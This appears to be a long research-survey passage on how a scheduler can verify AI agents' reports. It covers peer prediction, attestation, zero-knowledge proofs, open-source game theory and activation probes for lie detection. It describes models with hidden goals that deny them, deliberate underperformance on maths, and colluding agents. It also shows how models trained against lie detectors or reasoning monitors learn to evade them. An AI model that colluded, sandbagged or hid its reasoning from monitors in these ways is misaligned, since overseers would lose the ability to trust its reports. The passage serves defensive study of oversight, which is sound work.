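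Peer prediction did far better than direct judging when the participants were much larger than the scorer. Judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the scorer's size. Peer prediction also worked on a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

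The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still requires some questions of that kind.

Collusion is the main threat that the theorems leave out. The researchers ran a first test with four participants and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant did better on average by being honest, even when the other three were deceptive.

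The deceivers in this test shared an instruction but had not agreed on what to say. A group that put the same unusual phrase in all its answers could do better, because an expert that reads the phrase in one answer can then predict it much more easily in the others. Nobody has yet tested peer prediction against language models that coordinate this way. Copies of one model might choose the same phrase without communicating.

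## Checking records, computations and code

Copies of one model can coordinate because they are the same program. Software agents are also easier to check than people, because their owners can copy them for testing, rerun them on the same input and show their code. Cryptography makes some of these checks possible without revealing the program.

### Signed logs

A signed log is a record that nobody can rewrite without being detected. It relies on a *hash*, a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The cluster hashes each job record together with the previous record's hash, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. It signs this hash with a private key and sends it to outsiders. If the cluster later alters an old record, recomputing the hashes will no longer produce the one the outsiders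 hold. If the cluster arranges the hashes in a tree, it needs only about 20 of them to prove that a record belongs to a log of a million records, and it doesn't have to show the others.

Numbering the records also limits selective evidence, because a requester that shows only its three largest jobs out of ten cannot hide that seven are missing. But the log proves only who recorded what and in which order, so a requester that keeps its own log can still enter false figures or leave jobs out.

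### Proving which program ran

*Hardware attestation* proves which program a machine has loaded:

1. The manufacturer places a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The chip loads the program into protected memory, which the machine's owner cannot read or change, and computes the program's hash.
3. The scheduler sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hash, the random number and a key for sending encrypted messages to the program.
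5. The scheduler checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already inspected.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old report. The program runs at nearly its normal speed, so the method suits large models. However, the scheduler has to trust the manufacturer, and an owner with physical access to the chip may be able to break its protection.

### Proving an output without showing the model

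A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a *commitment* to its model's weights, the numbers set by training. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from substituting others later. The provider then computes the output y for an input x, along with a proof that the committed weights turn x into y. The scheduler checks the proof against x, y and the commitment, and learns nothing else about the weights.

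Checking can take much less work than rerunning the model, as an example from matrix arithmetic shows. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the provider reports that C is the product of two n-by-n tables, A and B. The scheduler can draw a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check takes less than a thousandth of the work. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and each number in r is equally likely to be any of the p possible values, a wrong C passes the check with a probability of at most 1/p. Some proof systems link checks of this kind through all the layers of a model and use commitments to hide the weights.

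Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token, or fragment of a word, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 trillion. The proof has to cover all of them in exact arithmetic, which is poorly suited to the rounding and exponentials that models use. The provider therefore does far more work to prove an answer than to produce it.

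The provider can save work by committing to every answer and proving only those the scheduler later picks at random. But if a proof took 1,000 times as much work as an answer, proving 1% of answers would still multiply the provider's total work by 11.

### From a proved computation to a true claim

All three methods prove facts about records or computations, but the scheduler needs a fact about the job. Suppose an approved program estimates a job's need from a description file, and the requester proves that the estimate came from that program. If the owner wrote a false description, the estimate is wrong even though the proof is valid.

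The requester can also leave out results. Suppose the program's estimates are spread evenly within 0.10 of the real need. A requester that runs it 20 times and submits only the highest estimate will overstate the need by 0.09 on average, even though every proof is valid. The scheduler can prevent this by choosing the program's random seed itself. To deal with false descriptions, it needs data that the requester does not control, such as the cluster's own measurements.

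A proof also doesn't show that the model reports truthfully. A model that adds 0.12 to every need it reports will still do so under attestation. But attestation can turn a habit, such as always reporting the need plus b, into a commitment. If attestation covers the prompt as well as the model, the scheduler can test that exact combination and then subtract the bias b with more confidence.

The owner could also install a program that measures each job's need and forwards the measurement unchanged. Committing to honesty in this way benefits the requester as well as the scheduler, as long as the owner installs the program before learning what the job needs.

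### Programs that read each other

Sometimes both sides have information to give, and each wants to see the other's program before committing. Suppose two agents each hold test results that would help the other. If both share, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both withhold, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent does better by withholding, whatever the other does.

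In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets players submit programs that can read each other's text before choosing an action. In this example, each agent could submit the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise withhold". Two copies of this program share and get 3 each. An agent that submits anything else faces a program that withholds, so it gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by changing its program, so honest sharing is an equilibrium even if the agents never meet again.

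Tennenholtz proved a general version for any number of players. The players choose a feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as severely as possible. Every player submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the outcome and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out the punishment for that player.

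Requiring identical text makes this arrangement fragile, since one extra space would lead both agents to withhold. *FairBot*, a program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Each can prove that if a proof of their mutual cooperation exists, they will both cooperate, because finding such a proof makes them cooperate. By Löb's theorem in logic, if a system can prove that a particular statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof.

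A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and the outcome can depend on what it does if it hasn't found one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a cautious program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and a trusting one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When the two meet with equal limits on proof length, the cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates.

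The argument uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program cooperates only after proving that the other will too, so it cannot be exploited. An agent that trusts its counterpart until it can prove bad intent can therefore be exploited by an equally capable one.

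Simulation is simpler than proof. A program can cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate how the other program would play against it and copy that move. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations lasts 20 steps on average. In the sharing example, a program that always withholds would get 1.2 on average against this program, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

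### Language models as readers of code

Proof searches are hard to apply to ordinary programs, but language models can read ordinary code and estimate what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and hid the programs' class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

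A 12% error rate is high for an agent deciding whether to reveal a secret, although newer models may do better. The test may also have been easier than real dealings, because the programs came from a public library and their writers had no reason to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten stages. Each program could read its opponent's current code, and before each new stage the models saw the previous stage's code. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. But the programs relied on reading code mainly in the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they then moved towards simple rules that responded to their opponent's past actions. The results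 are therefore weak evidence that transparent code, rather than repeated play, kept the agents cooperative.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain language instead of code. In each round, a language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Among nine strategies, the one that shared only with players that would share with it scored highest. Eight of the nine strategies, including its own copy, shared with it. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, and one shared with the strategy that never shares.

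The judge applied every strategy as written, so no player could describe one strategy and follow another. Glass also recalls an earlier tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

An agent may be willing to tell the truth but fear how the other side will use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that disclose private information only to counterparts whose programs commit them to an agreed response. Its main example is two countries close to war. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), works through the example in algebra. A commercial dispute can have the same structure.

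Suppose a claimant's agent demands 100 from a respondent's agent. The claimant knows whether its case is strong, with an 80% chance of winning in arbitration, or weak, with a 30% chance. The respondent thinks the two are equally likely. Arbitration costs each side 10, and the respondent can make one offer to settle.

A claimant with a weak case accepts 20, because it expects 30 from arbitration minus its cost of 10. A claimant with a strong case accepts no less than 70. If the respondent offers 70, it pays 70 every time. If it offers 20, it pays 20 half the time and loses an average of 90 in arbitration the other half, which averages 55. It therefore offers 20, and every strong case goes to arbitration, where the two sides together waste 20.

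The claimant has a file that proves how strong its case is, but the file also contains a trade secret. The respondent could gain 5 by using the secret, which would cost the claimant 15. If a claimant with a strong case shows the file, the respondent offers 70 and uses the secret, leaving the claimant with 55. The claimant does better by staying silent and going to arbitration, so the usual unravelling does not occur.

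Now suppose the claimant's program releases the file only if the respondent's program commits to pay 75 for a strong case and 25 for a weak one, and not to use the secret.

| Arrangement | Strong claimant receives | Weak claimant receives | Respondent's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 70 | 20 | 55 |
| Strong claimant discloses without conditions | 55 | 20 | 42.5 |
| Disclosure only to a committed respondent | 75 | 25 | 50 |

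Both sides gain from the conditional arrangement. A weak claimant would like to pass for a strong one and receive 75, but its file would show that it is weak. If it withholds the file, the respondent offers 20, as before.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each agent, whatever it privately knows, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. For example, a buyer and a seller with verifiable values could trade at the midpoint of those values whenever the buyer values the slot more. This would capture all the gains from trade, compared with 84% under the best rule without verification or a subsidy. But a file containing an owner's price limit proves only what the owner wrote, and a seller's owner can write an inflated limit.

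The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each agent can check the other's program before disclosing anything.
- The programs really control what the agents do, including how they use what they learn.
- Agents can withhold their private information but cannot falsify it when they disclose it.
- The agents start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is.
- The programs involved always finish running, and agents can use a shared random signal when the outcome calls for one.

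The commitments in the main theorem recognise only particular counterpart programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a program that simulates the others and sometimes cooperates outright, as in the simpler game above. An agent can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by replacing this program, where u is the largest payoff in the game. With u = 100 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2. The program must not be able to detect whether it is in a simulation, because it could then cooperate there and defect in the real interaction.

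Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if the claimant could prove the strength of its case without revealing the secret. It might do this with a zero-knowledge proof if a trusted party had signed the file and a program could calculate the strength of the case from it. The strength of most legal and commercial claims cannot be calculated this way.

### When agents cannot rely on the code they see

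Large neural networks are the hardest programs to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's weights as an opaque representation of behaviour, and notes that different weights can produce the same behaviour. It proposes writing agents' strategies as ordinary source code instead. An agent could keep its language model and use a short, readable program to control payments and access to files. That program could enforce a payment of 75, but it could not easily stop the model from giving away the secret in what it writes. Methods for reading a network's internals might partly close this gap.

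Showing the code may also leak information the agent wants to protect, such as a price limit in its prompt. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. They also propose placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other but cannot act outside it. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's program refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

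Even then, the outcome can reveal private information. If the price is the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, a seller with a cost of 0.30 that trades at 0.47 can infer that the buyer's value was 0.64, which may help the seller in later bargaining.

The most serious problem is that the program an agent shows may not be the one it runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that agents may be able to modify their code after inspection. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other agent but takes any action they choose. If both agents can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game without code reading. In the sharing example, both agents withhold. Testing an agent's responses doesn't solve the problem if the agent can tell tests from real interactions.

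Attestation can rule out such a switch on one machine, provided it covers the model, the prompt and the tools. But once the trade secret leaves the protected machine, attestation cannot stop the respondent's owner from using it through another agent.

Agents with credible programs can also fail to agree. In the dispute, any payment between 70 and 90 is better for both sides than arbitrating a strong case, but each may commit to the end of the range it prefers. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2025), two assistants trying to schedule a meeting each insist on their own favourite slot because each expects the other to give way, and no meeting takes place. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that detect such a clash and switch to an outcome that is better for both, here a third slot that is neither side's favourite. Under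 mild assumptions about what each side expects, adding this step never leaves an agent worse off in expectation.

Some commitments do not require reading code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If every agent commits, the environment enforces the plan. Otherwise, they all act freely. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can verify by watching what happens, such as a promise to pay 75, which a court or a loss of reputation could enforce. A promise not to use a trade secret is harder to enforce, because using the secret may leave no visible trace.

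Code reading can also hurt the receiver, because programs that read each other's code can bind themselves to an agreement to inflate their reports. Duclaux and colleagues used cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion, and found in experiments that it increased when the programs were more transparent to each other. A scheduler that relies on independent reports should therefore inspect both agents' code without letting them inspect each other's.

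## Reading a model's internals instead of its messages

A language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, might show whether it believes what it writes, which a signed log or an attested program does not show. Researchers try to learn from them whether the model believes a particular statement and what it is trying to achieve.

Knowing whether the model believes its own report would give the scheduler a cheap audit. Suppose a detector checks every report, catches a share t of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest reports. If the scheduler undoes the gain g from each lie it catches and fines every flagged sender F, lying does not pay when

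(t − f)F ≥ (1 − t)g

With t at 0.95 and f at 0.01, a fine of about 5% of the gain is enough, compared with five times the gain when the scheduler checked one report in six at random.

If the scheduler knew what the model is trying to achieve, it would know the bias b, which it needs to set the right price or cap.

Neither kind of knowledge reveals the state itself, since an agent can sincerely report a wrong figure. A lie detector would also flag a requester that reports 0.62 for a job that needs 0.50, even if the scheduler subtracts the bias and loses nothing. It would pass the report "between 0.30 and 1", which is true but can mislead.

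### Probes and the lies they catch

The usual detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind uses the activations h from one layer of the network and computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant c so that p is high for examples they labelled as lies and low for honest ones. The probe flags a statement when p exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest statements. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed h. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the alternative is to have another language model process the full text.

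In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of examples in which the prompt told a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They also cite *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues that covers lies that models were instructed or trained to tell. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings.

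Cooney and colleagues compared these two kinds of lie. For the instructed lies, they asked 31 models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was probably a lie. Detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 models that each had a hidden behaviour and denied it when asked. Some assumed that the user was a woman, for example, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. In one, a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, and a model that assumed the user was a woman chose feminine endings.

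The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
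| Probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four, so part of the problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. A language model that read the liar's written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

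### Better probes and what they still miss

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS* by using more varied training data and larger probes. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Their larger probes combined activations from six layers and many words. After a model's answer, the researchers could add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

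They tested these probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study. Two models can give the same denial of the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, so reading the denials could not show which was false. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five of the eight models. They scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at maths. The last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. Without the example, the model may not have recognised its own habit, in which case its denials were not lies.

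A much simpler measure, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful, did about as well as the probe. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

For the eighth model, the result depended heavily on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with free users. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, the model gave the same denials, but the probe flagged only 2% of them, no more than its false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no such goal when it is talking to free users. A scheduler that interviews an agent before hiring it could therefore get a sincere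 denial from an agent that later pursues the goal.

Probes may still help where an auditor shares the sender's bias. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and another such model, acting as auditor, would probably not flag those answers. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model tested. They did not need a second model with more accurate answers, because they compared what a model wrote with internal signs of what it represented as true.

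In agent tasks where the researchers told some agents to carry out a hidden side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

How encouraging these results are depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. One such claim would be that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach with current methods. Herrmann and Levinstein expressed similar doubts in the title of a 2023 post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

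A sceptic can also question the labels, because a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, or might learn to produce the words without any belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Confirming such a belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they already know how to expose in some other way. The newer probes strengthen the weak hope considerably, but testing them has the same limitation.

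### When most messages are honest

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are lies, and a detector catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest messages. It flags 95 lies and 99 honest messages, so it is right only 49% of the time when it fires. In general, if a share π of messages are lies, the chance that a flagged message is a lie is

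πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The false-alarm rate also depends on the data the detector was trained on. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) set detectors to catch 90% of lies in one dataset, after training some on that dataset and others on a different one. The table gives the paper's lowest and highest false-alarm rates for each model family, and adds the share of alarms that would be correct if lies were rare.

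| Detector | Honest messages flagged | Correct alarms if 1 message in 100 is a lie | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (catches 95% of lies) | 1% | 49% | 9% |
| Llama, same dataset | 0.3% | 75% | 23% |
| Llama, different dataset | 14% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen, same dataset | 1.9% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen, different dataset | 67% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

A scheduler that permanently ignored any agent after one alarm would end up ignoring many honest agents. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and errors are independent, an honest agent that sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

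Alarms are much more useful for deciding which reports to audit. In the example with 10,000 messages, the scheduler could check the 194 flagged messages and find 95 lies. To find as many with random checks, it would have to check 9,500 messages. But if the threat of these checks deters most liars, a larger share of the alarms will be false, and the scheduler must keep checking even when it rarely finds a lie.

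### When a detector becomes part of training

If the scheduler refuses requests that the detector flags, and the requester's owner trains its next model on the requests that were granted, the detector becomes part of that model's training, even if nobody planned this.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what a model learns under such a reward. They wrote about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the background facts show that the company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labeller valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected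 lie at −1. It preferred a lie worth R to the truth with probability

e^R / (e^R + e)

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one, although the paper states the second figure as 5%.

If the detector caught a share t of lies, a model that always lied, regardless of the detector, would score 2 − 3t on average, compared with 1 for honesty. Lying would score higher only if the detector caught less than a third of lies. But when the model learned by generating its own answers and seeing how they scored, it learned to produce lies that the detector missed. It lied in over 85% of cases, even with detectors that caught up to about 70% of lies in the original data.

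A random audit works because a liar can't tell which reports the scheduler will check. A detector's misses, by contrast, follow a pattern that a model can learn in training. The share of lies that a detector catches in a test may therefore be a poor guide to how well it deters a model that has trained against it.

Training with a detector can also produce honesty. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the model's answers were deceptive. Models trained on a fixed set of answers rather than their own lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for departing from an honest reference model brought deception close to zero, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% and a second monitor, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

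Larger models were easier to keep honest in the follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but 14% from one with 405 billion. Both rates are far higher than one would expect with a detector that misses only 1% of lies.

Google found a related effect in a model's written reasoning, which developers often monitor for signs of cheating. It analysed a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

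If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run with that pressure as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

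### What knowing the bias is worth

A detector that revealed an agent's aims could help even if the agent sent no messages. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer that lets an agent choose any action up to a cap. The payoffs are the same as on the cluster. The designer does not know the agent's bias, only how likely each possible bias is. These possible biases have a mean of b̄ and a variance of σ². They call a technology more interpretable when this variance is lower. If no possible bias is negative or larger than the resulting cap, the best cap is

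1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

The designer cannot improve on this by asking the agent for its bias and offering a different set of permissions for each answer. An agent with a large bias would claim whichever bias brought the most useful permissions. The designer's expected loss under the best cap is

b̄² + σ² − (2/3)(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − (2/3)E[b³]

where E[b³] is the average of the cubed bias. With a mean bias of 0.1 and no uncertainty, the cap is 0.90 and the loss is 0.0087. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, the cap falls to 0.86 and the loss rises to 0.0154.

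| Mean bias | Cap and loss with standard deviation 0 | Cap and loss with standard deviation 0.1 | Reduction in loss from removing the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.0087 | 0.86, 0.0154 | 0.0068 |
| 0.2 | 0.80, 0.0293 | 0.78, 0.0332 | 0.0039 |
| 0.4 | 0.60, 0.0747 | 0.59, 0.0726 | −0.0021 |

Bergemann and colleagues describe alignment and interpretability as "substitutes in the instrument, but complements in value". The instrument is the cap, which depends only on the sum b̄² + σ², so the designer tightens it in the same way for a larger average bias as for more uncertainty. But reducing either one is worth more when the other is low. An agent with a small average bias gets a lot of freedom, so it could do more damage if it turned out to be badly biased. When the average bias is large, the tight cap already prevents much of that damage.

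At a mean bias of 0.4, the designer does slightly better when the bias varies, because the cap limits the harm from an agent with a bias of 0.5, while an agent with a bias of 0.3 is more useful than one with a bias of 0.4. In general, for bias distributions symmetric around their mean, less variation helps the designer only when the cap is more than twice the mean bias.

The table doesn't show that information about an agent can hurt the designer, because it compares agents whose biases are actually more or less spread out around the same mean. An inspection tool reveals whether a particular agent's bias is 0 or 0.2 without changing it. The designer could then leave an unbiased agent free and cap a biased one at 0.80, for an average loss of 0.0147. Inspection alone therefore reduces the loss by only 0.0008, compared with 0.0068 from a training process that reliably produced a bias of 0.1.

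Current probes are also far from measuring b. None of these experiments estimated the size of a bias, and in the hidden-goal tests the researchers asked about specific goals, so an auditor would have to guess which goals to ask about. Some models also may not have stable aims to find. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Herrmann and Levinstein on when AI systems can be interpreted as literally having preferences.

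### Who could inspect a rival's model

The researchers in these studies could read the models' activations because they owned the models or used ones whose weights anyone can download. A scheduler that deals with another company's agent normally sees only that agent's messages. It could ask for the model's weights, but sharing them would give away a valuable product. Anyone with both the weights and the prompt could also look for the owner's price limit or test which offers the agent accepts. Honest owners have good reasons to refuse, so a refusal is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

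The owner could instead run the probe itself and send the score, but that score would be another unverified message from an interested party. Attestation could prove that an agreed probe ran on the agreed model and prompt, and the protected machine could send the scheduler only the result. The simpler measure, which uses the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying a lie, might need less access, since a provider can report those probabilities without revealing the weights. The scheduler would still need proof that the probabilities came from the same model and prompt that produced the report.

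If the requester's owner has a copy of the probe, it can train its next model to evade it. The scheduler could keep the probe secret by loading it into the protected machine in encrypted form, but an owner that sends enough requests can still learn about the probe from which ones the scheduler refuses. A company that probes its own agents avoids most of these problems, because it controls the weights, the prompt and the training, and can avoid using one of its detectors to shape any of them.
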